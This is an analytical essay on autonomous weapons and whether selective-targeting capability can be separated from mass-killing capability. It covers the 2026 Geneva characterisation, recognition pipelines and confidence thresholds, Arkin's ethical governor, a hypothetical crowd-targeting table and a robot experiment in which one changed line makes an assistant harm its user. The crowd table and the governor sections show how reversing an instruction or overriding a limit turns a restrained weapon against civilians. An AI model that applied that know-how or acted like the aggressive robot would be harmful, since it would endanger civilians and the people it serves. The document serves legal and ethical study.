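# Autonomous Weapons and Dual Use: Can the Capability for Restraint Be Separated from the Capability for Mass Killing?

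## What is an autonomous weapon, and what does "dual use" mean here?

An autonomous weapon is one that identifies, selects and attacks targets on its own once a person has activated it. Such weapons are older than the current wave of artificial intelligence. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, entered service in 1980 and runs the whole sequence from search to firing without operator input. More than twenty other states have since adopted it. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) points out that weapons of this sort have mostly been used against missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. Machine learning is widening the range of targets and of places where they are used. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a 2024 attack near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine,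 in which ten drones flew into a field and killed at least two soldiers. According to the drones' maker, AI identified the targets.

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that a machine able to tell a tank from an ambulance will spare the ambulance. Opponents answer that the same machine will find the ambulance just as well if instructed to attack it, and that an army can launch large numbers of these machines at once. Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can build the capability for selective strikes without also building the capability for mass killing.

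### The Geneva characterisation

On 4 September 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report that characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ..." that can find a target, choose it and attack it with fatal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The wording is in paragraph 25, which Sari quotes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. The Group drafts texts by consensus under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty of 128 states that restricts particular weapons such as mines and booby-traps. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW in Geneva since 2014.

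The test is what the system can do. Shortly before the adoption, the Group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put this shared understanding on record. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," he said, according to the automatic United Nations transcript. He explained that neither the purpose behind a design nor a system's primary function decides the matter, and that the Group had considered proposals based on either and not adopted them. A manufacturer therefore cannot take a lethal weapon out of the category by describing it as defensive.

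Paragraph 25 also covers instructions that people give beforehand. On the chair's account, a weapon still fits the characterisation when people have set the class or characteristics of potential targets and the system then works out which objects to attack. It falls outside only when the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or group of targets, such as a particular formation they have identified.

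The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it detects something to attack. Before launch, people have judged that active enemy radars are lawful targets, assembled a library of their signals, and set how closely a signal must match. After launch, the Harpy searches its area, compares the signals it detects with the library, and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar goes silent. People chose the category of target but not the particular radar it attacks. If choosing the category were enough to exclude a weapon from the definition, the definition would cover no weapons, because (as Sari notes) the usual working assumption is that no autonomous weapon defines its own set of targets.

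An anti-radiation missile fired at a radar whose position the crew already knows uses rather similar sensing, but it is not an autonomous weapon because the crew picked the radar and the missile only corrects its own aim. On the usual view in Geneva, mines are not autonomous weapons either, since they react to whatever sets them off without comparing it to anything. A separate CCW protocol governs them. The Bakhmut drones are autonomous weapons because their crew chose a field and the software found the soldiers in it.

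This wording is not law. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Turkey's delegate stated for the record that paragraph 25 is descriptive only, and that in November the treaty's members failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The wording is also broad. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". Sari's EJIL: Talk! post argues that "operating together" is looser, so that in a network of sensors, computers and launchers the combination that counts as the weapon may change from one attack to the next. A limit that engineers build into one device may therefore not restrain the combination.

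### Remotely piloted weapons and decision-support systems

Most armed drones are remotely piloted, though people often call any armed drone a "killer robot". The crew of an American MQ-9 Reaper may sit thousands of kilometres from the aircraft, but they watch its video feed, choose the target and release the missile. Human choices can still be crude. In *signature strikes*, American drone crews attacked groups of unidentified men because their behaviour fitted a pattern associated with terrorism. *Targeting people* (2019), by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, accepts that people intervened before and during every such use of force, but objects that the categories used to select targets did not match the legal definitions of who may be attacked. The same objection would apply equally to an autonomous weapon that used those categories.

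Decision-support systems are software that recommends actions but does not fire weapons. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* (Wolf, 2025) includes in this category programs that suggest targets or calculate the likely harm to civilians. Israel's Habsora ("the Gospel") is the best-known example. According to press reports, it cross-references telephone data, imagery and locations, for instance to check that a flagged phone is at a given address, and passes the result to people. At least one human decision comes between the program's output and any strike.

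Sari accepts, however, that some of these tools may leave the operator with little to do but confirm. An officer who hurriedly approves a long list of proposed targets may exercise no more judgement than the person who launches a Harpy over a known air-defence zone, and possibly less. The distinction between these tools and autonomous weapons is still worth keeping, because it shows where a person could say no. But the same recognition software can be used in both. If an armed force connects the software's output directly to a weapon, it becomes part of an autonomous weapon even if the software itself is unchanged.

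### Three meanings of "dual use"

In export control, dual-use goods are goods with both civilian and military applications. Much of the technology in autonomous weapons is dual use in this sense. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, from Air University, the US Air Force's centre for professional education, notes that the enabling research has come mainly from companies and universities working on things like self-driving cars. It adds that adapting this technology for military use takes further work, because the software needs data specific to its task and far more resistance to interference than civilian products have.

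Biologists use "dual use" differently, for research that could do both good and harm, whether or not a military is involved. In 2011 two laboratories announced that they had made a bird flu virus spread between ferrets. The researchers wanted to know which changes in wild viruses should cause alarm. Critics feared that the results would help someone start a pandemic.

For autonomous weapons, "dual use" has a narrower sense than either of these, in which one military capability serves both selective attack and mass attack. The problem is harder here because the customer is the same in both cases. Export licensing can separate sales to a car maker from sales to an army, and a laboratory can keep a method to itself, but neither helps much when the same brigade may use a weapon lawfully one day and unlawfully another. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation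 that acts as guardian of the law of war, has this worry about weapons that target people. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse them in ways that make violations worse. The ICRC bases this warning on experience with other weapons, so it is an analogy, though a reasonable one.

A *capability* is something a system can do. The Harpy, for example, can detect a radar signal, compare it with a library of signals and dive on its source. A *setting* is a value or instruction that determines how a capability is used, such as the contents of that library. *Restraint* means not attacking something the system can attack, because a rule, a setting or a person forbids it. Two uses need not share every capability. With a different library the Harpy might attack a different radar, but no library would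 enable it to recognise a pedestrian. A weapon that recognises people is more troubling, because soldiers and civilians have the same shape.

### What the law of war asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, binds people and states, whatever machine they use. Three of its rules matter most here.

Distinction means that an attacker may aim only at fighters and military objects. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Wounded and surrendering soldiers may not be attacked, which is one reason the ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A tank or a warship is easy to classify because it is military by its nature, but the status of other objects can change. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while but has gone back to carrying passengers by the time the weapon strikes.

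Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. The attacker must not go ahead if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The rule allows some civilian deaths, and applying it requires a value judgement that sensors do not provide.

Before and during an attack, the attacker must take precautions. This means doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and methods that keep civilian harm down, and, when several targets offer a similar advantage, choosing the one that endangers civilians least.

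Autonomous weapons make it hard to meet the duty to verify targets, because the person who activates one does not yet know what it will hit. The ICRC (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, holds that users must ensure in advance that every strike the weapon could make will be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. That is possible only under strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings. In *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Sari objects that verification concerns a particular object. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish that the thing in front of the sensor is a launcher rather than an ice-cream van, and at the moment of activation there is nothing in front of the sensor. Sari seems right about the logic, but the ICRC's limits can make this gap in verification nearly harmless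 in some settings, such as open sea with only warships in range. They do much less in a town. If Sari is right, some of the restraint has to be inside the machine from launch onwards, whereas on the ICRC's view it lies in the limits people impose before launch.

### Selective is not the same as lawful

Under the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an attack is indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military target, if its weapon cannot be directed at one, or if its effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Rockets fired in the general direction of a city are the usual example. SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that lawyers disagree about whether "specific" allows a whole class of targets, a reading that would suit weapons that work from a stored target profile.

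A selective attack hits chosen targets and spares others, but the choice may be monstrous. At Srebrenica in July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces separated the men and boys from the women and small children and killed about 8,000 of the men and boys. In Rwanda in 1994, militias at roadblocks checked identity cards, which recorded ethnicity, and killed those identified as Tutsi. The killers selected their victims with great care, and greater accuracy would have made the crimes worse because the wrong lay in whom they chose.

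The law treats uncontrolled effects and deliberate attacks on civilians as different wrongs. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its December 2025 draft, contained one prohibition on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, and a separate one on making civilians the object of attack. Better recognition software helps an army respect the first prohibition but does nothing to make it respect the second.

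Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who made the Bakhmut drones, said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" (quoted in Castellanos-Jankiewicz). If that describes the weapon accurately, its selectivity came almost entirely from the person who marked out the field. The attack was aimed at fighters because soldiers were in the field, but the same weapon on the same settings would also have killed any farm workers there.

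### Weapons of mass destruction, and the question in three parts

Scale needs its own definition. In August 1948 the United Nations Commission for Conventional Armaments defined weapons of mass destruction to separate its work from that of the atomic negotiators. It listed atomic explosives, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapons with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect" to the atomic bomb or the others on the list. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths and does not specify whether the effect must come from a single device. The dispute over swarms (many uncrewed weapons that coordinate during an attack) begins with this second omission.

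The 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction does not depend on how selectively a weapon kills, and a high death toll is not enough to meet it. The killers in Rwanda murdered at least half a million people, largely with machetes and small arms, but nobody classes a machete as a weapon of mass destruction. They needed a very large number of willing participants, whereas a weapon that finds its own victims might need far fewer.

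Whether the capability for restraint can be separated from the capability for mass killing depends on three claims: that the same weapon serves selective and mass attack equally well, that it is cheap enough to buy in bulk, and that its limits can be altered. Any of these could be true while the others are false. A weapon might suit both kinds of attack but be too expensive to buy in bulk, and a cheap, plentiful one would be much less frightening if nobody could alter its limits.

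- The capability is shared: the sensing, recognition and guidance that let a weapon strike chosen targets and spare the rest would also let it attack a whole population or a chosen part of it. This is false wherever the selective weapon lacks something that mass attack needs, as the Harpy lacks any means of recognising a person.
- The capability scales to mass killing: with enough copies, a small number of people could kill on a scale comparable to that of the weapons on the 1948 list. This is false if production, cost, defences or the need for crews keeps the numbers down.
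- Restraint cannot be fixed in place: whoever controls the weapon can change its settings, drop the rule or overrule the person that held it back, and no design, law or contract reliably prevents this. This is false if some safeguard holds even against an owner who wants it gone.

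## How does a weapon's software choose a target, and which parts of it hold it back?

On 6 July 2026 Russian forces sent a drone against a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) cites New York Times reporting that investigators found no antenna in the wreckage, but did find a small commercial computer with software trained to recognise propane tanks. The drone went for the tanks, missed, hit a wall and killed three people sheltering nearby.

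People chose the petrol station and decided that the software should look for propane tanks. The software found the tanks, but the drone failed to hit them. Some parts of this process are capabilities, and others are settings that somebody could have changed before take-off. Target recognition usually has six steps (sensing, detection, classification, tracking, selection and attack), and the mix of capabilities and settings differs from step to step.

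### From sensor to attack

A weapon's sensor may be a camera, a thermal imager or a radar. Detection is a capability, and it changes only when someone changes the hardware. Imaging radar, for example, works at night and through cloud, but an ordinary camera does not. The settings at this step are the area and the hours in which the weapon may search. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, describes a Swedish drone that chose and bombed a target by itself but relied on a map that a person had drawn. A boundary on such a map is a setting because the camera works equally well beyond it.

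*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) defines detection as locating the regions of an image where a target may be, and classification as giving each region a category, such as an oil tanker.

Detection is nearly all capability rather than restraint, and much of it is freely available. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested public detectors on military footage for the Dutch research institute TNO and several European defence firms. Most of the detectors had been trained on 328,000 everyday photographs covering 91 kinds of object, including apples and clocks. The researchers used settings to limit the outputs to "person" and "vehicle", but the software could already detect people. *Warfare* (2026) makes a similar point about self-driving cars, whose computer vision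 closely resembles that of autonomous weapons even where the training data differ.

A classifier returns a score for each category it has learned, and somebody has to decide how high a score must be before the weapon may act on it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, gives the general form of such an output as a model identifying a certain militant with a certain percentage of certainty. How well the scores separate one category from another is a capability of the classifier, while the cut-off, or confidence threshold, is a setting. A lower threshold catches more real targets but also lets through more false ones, and no threshold prevents both missed targets and false ones unless the scores separate the categories perfectly.

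The categories that a classifier can tell apart are part of its capability, while the list of categories that the weapon may attack is a setting. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) argues that the promised gain in precision is available only if someone has first sorted potential targets into categories. Adding a category takes new examples and further training, which is more work than editing the list but far less than designing a weapon. Staples warns that the next drone could just as well learn to recognise people. This is true of people in general, since public detectors already recognise them, but telling one group of people from another depends on whether the difference is visible in an image.

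Tracking follows a single object from one video frame to the next. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, describes drones that memorise the image of a target and follow it as it moves. If a person picked that target, the drone is still a remotely piloted weapon with automated help on the final approach. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes at 10–20% under manual control and 70–80% with autonomous navigation. Those figures measure how often drones reached their targets, not whether they were the right targets. Tracking has few settings, mainly how long to keep following and what to do when the object disappears behind a building.

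Most of the settings apply during target selection. By then the software has a list of objects, each with a label, a score and a position. It checks whether the label is on the target list, whether the score clears the threshold, whether the position and time are permitted, and whether a hospital or other protected site is too close. People enter these limits beforehand, and checking them takes little capability beyond comparing numbers. The limit on civilian harm is more complicated to apply, because the software must first estimate how many bystanders an attack would kill. Making that estimate takes capability, but the limit itself is a number that somebody picks.

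Israel's war in Gaza shows how much a limit on civilian deaths can matter, although the software there belonged to decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons. One of these systems, Lavender, rates people in Gaza on their suspected links to armed groups (Human Rights Watch, 2024). Fortune (2024), summarising an investigation by +972 Magazine, reports that the army decided it could accept as many as 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas operative. The army disputes the general picture. In a statement that Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes, it says the database is used to cross-reference intelligence and is not a list of operatives eligible for attack. According to the NZ Herald, it also told reporters that its tools had if anything reduced collateral damage. Whatever the true figure was, an army can raise or lower such a limit by giving an order, without any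 engineering.

In the attack itself, the guidance and the explosive are capabilities. The settings are the conditions for breaking off, as the Harpy does when a radar goes silent, and the requirement that a person approve the strike. Technically, human approval is one more condition that the software waits for, even though it looks like the firmest restraint. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Ukraine's official position is that it does not field systems that select and engage targets without a person, and that it prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of interception. The drones over Bakhmut reportedly did not require human approval, although Kyiv has not confirmed the attack.

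Human approval can also be required but involve very little scrutiny. Longreads (2024), in an extract from the +972 investigation, quotes a source who said officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target Lavender proposed, just long enough to check that the target was male.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, worked out the fullest design for building restraint into the machine itself. He described it in technical reports from 2007 onwards and in a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. Arkin hypothesized that robots could behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do.

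The architecture has four parts, according to the abstract reproduced in FoAM's *robot ethics*. The ordinary control software is supposed to keep to ethical limits from the outset. A governor suppresses any unethical action the control software still proposes. An adaptive component, loosely modelled on emotion, changes the robot's behaviour after a violation, and an advisor tells operators what they are responsible for. The governor is named after the device James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep them within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that would carry it out, so that every lethal action gets a second check before it goes ahead.

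The software that checks a proposed attack uses four kinds of information. The control software supplies the proposed attack. The sensors supply candidate targets, each with a category (such as combatant or noncombatant) and a measure of certainty. A military network adds outside intelligence. The last input is a set of rules. The designers wrote each rule as a logical condition with an explanation in plain English. Prohibitions from the law of war are in long-term storage, and the rules of engagement for the mission are in short-term storage. For example, one rule becomes active when the system has recognised a target close to a cultural landmark.

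The governor then works through the rules in order. It first asks whether the target has passed the certainty threshold for the mission. Next it tests every active prohibition, and a single one that applies is enough to stop the attack. It then looks for at least one obligation, such as a mission rule that enemy convoys must be engaged. Permission alone does not suffice, a point on which Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, insist. Only after this does the governor consider proportionality, by searching the available weapons and release points for a combination that would hit the target with the least harm to others. If D stands for a sufficiently certain target, F for the prohibitions, O for the obligations and P for acceptable harm, the condition is:

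fire only if D and not (F₁ or F₂ or …) and (O₁ or O₂ or …) and P

If any term fails, the governor blocks the attack, the robot goes back to its mission, and the planning software and the operator receive the reason. The design therefore errs towards not firing, a merit that is unusual in a weapon.

Arkin's group tested the governor in a simulator with an armed drone that carried missiles and guided bombs. One scenario was based on a September 2006 Associated Press report that American forces had declined to bomb Taliban fighters gathered at a funeral. The simulated drone found the fighters inside its permitted zone and proposed an attack, but the governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as a protected cultural landmark. In another scenario, the drone found a convoy near a hospital, a crowded apartment block and a parked taxi. The governor rejected release points that would have damaged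 either building and chose one that spared both, though the strike would probably have killed anyone in the taxi.

These runs show that the logic works as written, but they do not test whether a drone could tell fighters from mourners. Both scenarios began after the software had correctly recognised its targets, and the researchers described accurate recognition as a major assumption of the project. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises the same problem, asking how anyone can ensure that a robot classifies the situation correctly before the governor applies its rules. If the software classifies a farmer as a combatant with high certainty, the weapon may kill the farmer even when every later check works correctly.

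The proportionality check has a different weakness. The prototype rated the military importance of a target from one to five and looked up how much collateral damage each rating permitted. A rating of one allowed none, and a rating of five allowed high damage. The values were hypothetical, chosen for the demonstration, but the structure matters more. An officer can switch off most of the check by entering a five, without touching the code. A person still makes the legal judgement about whether the harm would be excessive, when filling in the table and rating the target.

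Overrides get unusually frank treatment from Arkin and colleagues. The governor's answer is a single true-or-false value, the permission to fire, and so is the operator's override. The system combines the two with an "exclusive or", which means that an override flips whatever the governor decided:

| Governor's decision | Operator overrides? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Cannot fire |
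| Do not fire | Yes | Can fire |
| Fire | No | Can fire |
| Fire | Yes | Cannot fire |

The override logic can either stop or permit an attack, so the designers made permitting one harder. One operator can stop an attack immediately. Two people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior, must give coded authorisation to permit an attack that the governor has blocked. The screen lists each rule they would break, and they must tick these off one by one. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues did not recommend using the override that permits attacks, and thought it might be wise to leave it out so that the system could only err by holding fire.

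That advice is close to an admission of the main problem. Everything that restrains the robot in this design is a rule, a threshold, a rating or a procedure, and each rule has a marker for whether it is active. The sensing, recognition and aiming all work without the governor, which the researchers conceived as an addition to an existing control system. They also provided for its removal, in which case the operator should receive a warning about the consequences. Whether engineers can lock such a component in place is a separate question, which the researchers did not try to answer with the prototype.

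Later researchers mostly adopted the governor's architecture. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) credits Arkin's group with the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine and describes a new version of the governor that monitored conversations between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. In an interview with Robohub, Arkin called this an "intervening" governor and said the architecture was meant to be general. The move to health care makes sense because a care robot that steps in too often is a nuisance, while a weapon that misreads its surroundings can kill someone.

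*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes researchers who used model checking, a method that works through all the states a program can reach, to prove that an autonomous aircraft would always pick the course of action with the fewest ethical concerns. Such a proof covers the program's reasoning but does not establish whether its information about the world is accurate. The survey also notes that constraint-based governors have the practical advantage of being able to report which rule blocked an action, but concludes that no known governor could work out whether an attack is proportionate.

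### A crowd of 1,000 people

A hypothetical example shows how a weapon's settings and capability combine. Suppose an anti-personnel autonomous weapon, or a group of them, passes over a crowd of 1,000 people, 20 of whom are combatants. The software detects everyone, gives each person one label and attacks according to its instructions.

| Case | Combatants attacked (of 20) | Civilians attacked (of 980) | Combatants among those attacked |
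|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Low threshold: finds 95% of combatants, mislabels 2% of civilians | 19 | about 20 | about half |
| (b) High threshold: finds 70% of combatants, mislabels 0.1% of civilians | 14 | about 1 | about 93% |
| (c) Classifier of (a), instruction reversed | 1 | about 960 | about 0.1% |
| (d) No classifier, everyone attacked | 20 | 980 | 2% |

In case (a), the classifier finds 95% of combatants and wrongly labels only 2% of civilians as combatants, but the weapon still kills about one civilian for every combatant because the crowd contains 49 times as many civilians. The same software used on a group of 500 combatants and 500 civilians would attack 475 combatants and 10 civilians. An error rate is therefore of little use without an estimate of how many combatants and civilians are likely to be in front of the sensor, and choosing where and when to use the weapon may protect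 civilians more than improving the classifier.

Case (b) uses the same software with a different threshold. Five more combatants escape, and about 19 fewer civilians die. A commander who wants a selective attack can therefore have one without any new technology, but will miss more targets. The commander can also move the threshold back when the pressure to find targets rises.

Case (c) uses the same software as case (a). The weapon still labels 19 of the 20 combatants and about 960 of the 980 civilians correctly, but it now attacks everyone without the combatant label. The 20 or so civilians who survive are those who would have died by mistake in case (a). A better classifier would not help. With the threshold of case (b) and the instruction reversed, about 979 civilians would die. The reversal works only because the software already detects civilians as people, so it would not work with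 software that registered only tanks.

Case (d) limits what one should conclude from this, because attacking the entire crowd needs no classifier and kills 20 more civilians than case (c). An attacker who wants to kill everyone in a place can use artillery, and recognition software adds nothing to the killing. The software matters to an attacker who wants to kill some people and spare others, whether those spared are civilians or the attacker's own side.

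The table leaves out people killed because they were near a target. If the commander in case (b) allowed 15 civilian deaths for each combatant, the lower of the two figures in Fortune's account, the limit would permit 210 civilian deaths alongside 14 combatants, compared with one death from mistaken identity. A limit that high outweighs any difference between good and mediocre recognition.

It also assumes that the weapon classifies each person only once. If it circled and classified everyone ten times, and its mistakes were independent, the chance of mislabelling a given civilian at least once would rise from 2% to about 18%, which would mean nearly 180 people. The true rise would be smaller because real mistakes are not independent. Somebody carrying a long spade, for example, is likely to look like a rifleman on every pass. Still, a longer permitted time creates more opportunities for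 error even if the threshold stays the same.

### Why the error rates are worse in the field

Figures like the 2% and 0.1% in the example come from tests, which use pictures that resemble the ones the software learned from. Engineers call the difference between the training data and the data a system receives after deployment *distribution shift*. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) explains the problem for search-and-rescue drones, which may encounter visual conditions unlike any in the data their developers collected.

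Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested how a change of scene affects the recognition of 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images. A modern network trained on two simple scenes recognised 96.8% of held-out vehicles from those scenes. On three new, more cluttered scenes, its accuracy fell to 22.8%, where guessing would give 2.5%. When Shaya blanked out the vehicle in an ordinary test and left only its surroundings, a network still named the right type 63.3% of the time, because it had partly learned which vehicles appeared against which backgrounds. This reduced accuracy in new scenes, where hiding the background raised it to 30.8%.

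Changes in viewing angle reduced accuracy similarly. When the radar looked down at an angle 15 degrees away from the nearest one in the training data, average accuracy was 57%, and at 45 degrees it was 26%. A result on incomplete libraries is more worrying for weapons. Shaya gave the network images from the test angle for most vehicle types but not for a few. At a gap of 45 degrees, the network recognised those few only 9.0% of the time, against 22.4% when it had no images from that angle for any type, and it misidentified most of them as types it had seen from that angle. Software in that position reports a type on its list instead of reporting that it is unsure, which is how Sari's ice-cream van might be identified as a rocket launcher.

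Shaya tried a larger network with broader training, which had learned from about 180,000 radar images. It did slightly worse in the new scenes, at 16.8%, and relied more heavily on backgrounds. These are laboratory networks with limited training, so an army's own system may well score higher. The size of the drop is harder to dismiss, since it appeared in every new scene.

Accuracy on camera images is also uneven. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) ran a general-purpose image model on 289 pictures of military vehicles cut from three public videos from Ukraine. It classified 81% correctly in one video, 88% in another and 45% in the third, and they link the variation to video quality. The sample is small and the model had no special training for the task. But a user who had seen only the two better videos would have expected an error rate under 20%, when the rate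 on the third was 55%.

Liezenga and colleagues tested public detectors on footage that the consortium had recorded and kept private, so no public model could have learned from it. The best detector reached an average precision of 29.3% (a score that combines finding objects with avoiding false alarms, not the percentage of correct answers). On a stricter version of the measure, no detector passed 10% for small objects seen from the air, which is how most objects appear in drone footage. Some of the poor scores had trivial causes, such as a predicted outline that left off a tank's gun barrel. The researchers still concluded that training on military images remains crucial.

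Armies at war have many such images. CSIS reports that Ukrainian software now recognises targets at an average of one kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres, but needs a constant supply of fresh data to stay accurate because the enemy keeps changing its camouflage and decoys. In figures the Kyiv Independent relayed in 2024, Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition programme, identified tanks correctly about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow, while soldiers managed 84%. Newer systems probably do better, but an average can hide the conditions in which a system fails, such as snow.

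A commander may also not learn of the failure in time. When nobody is on the ground to confirm a deployed detector's answers, the obvious way to check it is to estimate its accuracy from its own outputs. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) finds that a common family of such methods tends to overestimate performance once conditions change, and proposes a correction. This weakens the threshold as a restraint. A threshold that gave a false-label rate of 0.1% in tests might give 1% in an unfamiliar town, and case (b) would then kill about 10 civilians where the commander expected one, even though no setting had changed.

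All of these tests involve objects that can be correctly identified by sight, such as a T-72. The crowd example assumes that software can also tell a combatant from a civilian by sight, which is harder. Uniforms and weapons help where fighters wear and carry them openly. Elsewhere, a system has to infer status from other information, as Lavender did. According to the +972 extract, the army knew that Lavender made what the army regarded as errors in about 10% of cases, sometimes marking people with only a loose connection to an armed group. That figure is a share of the people Lavender marked, so it is comparable to the last column of the table, where 7% are wrong in case (b) and about half in case (a). The 10% also depends on whom the army chose to count as a member.

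## Does building a restrained machine also build an unrestrained one?

In the crowd example, reversing one instruction made a hypothetical weapon attack civilians. Two roboticists have tried much the same thing on real machines. Alan Winfield, of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, recalls in Robohub's *The dark side of ethical robots* (2016) that a BBC radio presenter asked him in 2014 whether being able to make an ethical robot meant being able to make an unethical one. The answer was obviously yes, but Winfield had not realised how little work it would take. His colleague Dieter Vanderelst designed an experiment in which a robot helped a player to win a game, and then turned the robot against the player by changing one line of code.

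### The shell game

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) start with the street swindle in which a player bets on which cup hides a ball. They imagine a player with a robot assistant, Walter, whose X-ray vision shows where the ball is. Walter points out the right cup and stops the player from choosing the wrong one.

In the laboratory, two marked spots on the floor of a small arena replaced the cups, and a robot chose a spot by walking onto it. Two Nao robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall, played the game. A red one stood in for the human, and a blue one was the assistant. At the start of each trial, the blue robot received the location of the correct spot. The red robot did not have this information. It set off towards a spot the experimenters had selected and kept going unless the blue robot pointed to the other spot or got in the way.

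The blue robot ran software that Vanderelst and Winfield call an Ethical Layer. Like Arkin's governor, it sits on top of an ordinary control system, but it can start an action as well as block one. About once a second it ran three modules in turn.

The generation module always listed the same five possible actions: do nothing, walk to the left spot, walk to the right spot, point to the left spot, or point to the right spot.

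For each action, the prediction module calculated the final positions of the "human" and the assistant. It assumed that the red robot was heading for whichever spot was closest to its current direction of travel, and it extended both robots' paths at their current speeds. If the paths came within half a metre, it predicted that both robots would stop there, because their ordinary controllers avoided collisions. If the action was pointing, it assumed that the red robot would trust the signal and change course.

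The evaluation module scored those positions. If d is a robot's predicted final distance from the wrong spot, in metres, its score is

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

This gives about 0.08 to a robot standing on the wrong spot, 0.5 to one a quarter of a metre away, and almost 1 to one a metre away. Every action had a score for the human, q_h, and a score for the assistant, q_e, which the module combined into a total. If the best and worst totals differed by more than 0.2, the robot carried out the action with the highest total.

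The changed line is the one that calculates the total:

| Version | Total to maximise | Human heads for the correct spot | Human heads for the wrong spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q_h | Robot does nothing | Robot points to the correct spot, and the human switches |
| Competitive | q_e | Robot goes to the correct spot and blocks the human | Robot goes to the correct spot and ignores the human |
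| Aggressive | −q_h | Robot points to the wrong spot, and the human switches | Robot does nothing |

Suppose the red robot is walking towards the wrong spot. The human's score will be about 0.08 if the assistant does nothing and nearly 1 if it points to the correct spot, so the ethical version points. Adding a minus sign changes the totals to −0.08 and nearly −1. Doing nothing now has the higher total, so the assistant stands by while the human loses. Both versions use the same list of actions, predictions and scores.

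The competitive version harmed the human only as a side effect of collecting the reward. The aggressive version never went to the correct spot itself, so it collected no reward and achieved only the human's loss.

### Why the experimenters looked beyond engineering

Vanderelst and Winfield argue that ethical and unethical behaviour "require the same cognitive machinery". A robot that protects someone needs a model of where that person is going and what would hurt them, and a robot that harms someone can use the same model. The published version, *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2018), discusses who might change a robot from protecting people to harming them, and what could stop them.

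A manufacturer could build in bad behaviour from the start, which Vanderelst and Winfield compare to the Volkswagen diesel emissions scandal of 2015. They see no technical remedy for this, although standards and the fear of exposure would discourage it. A user or support engineer could choose harmful settings, by accident or on purpose, which is a reason not to make ethics settings adjustable. But hackers might be able to alter even fixed rules. Encrypting the rules or checking them against a secure server would deter some hackers, but probably not those prepared to steal the keys. All these defences depend on the honesty of people or companies with access to the rules, which engineering cannot guarantee, so Vanderelst and Winfield look to law and regulation.

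Their recommendation about ethical robots changed between the two versions. In 2016 they still supported building them, and Winfield wrote on Robohub that the benefits "far outweigh the risks". By February 2018, in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, Winfield seriously doubted whether anyone should put ethical decision-making into driverless cars and other safety-critical robots. The experiment was the same in both versions, but the later one gives much more space to hackers, particularly the possibility that someone could change the ethics settings of an entire fleet of cars at once.

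The middle remedy, locking owners out of the ethics settings, makes sense for cars but is hard to apply to autonomous weapons. Their owners are armies, which will expect to decide what the weapons attack.

### How far the result reaches

Vanderelst and Winfield ran three replications of each condition, in a toy game with a robot in place of the person. The small number matters less than it would in most experiments, because a minus sign reverses a ranking. They call the outcome "hardly surprising". The runs confirm that two physical robots behaved as the formula implied.

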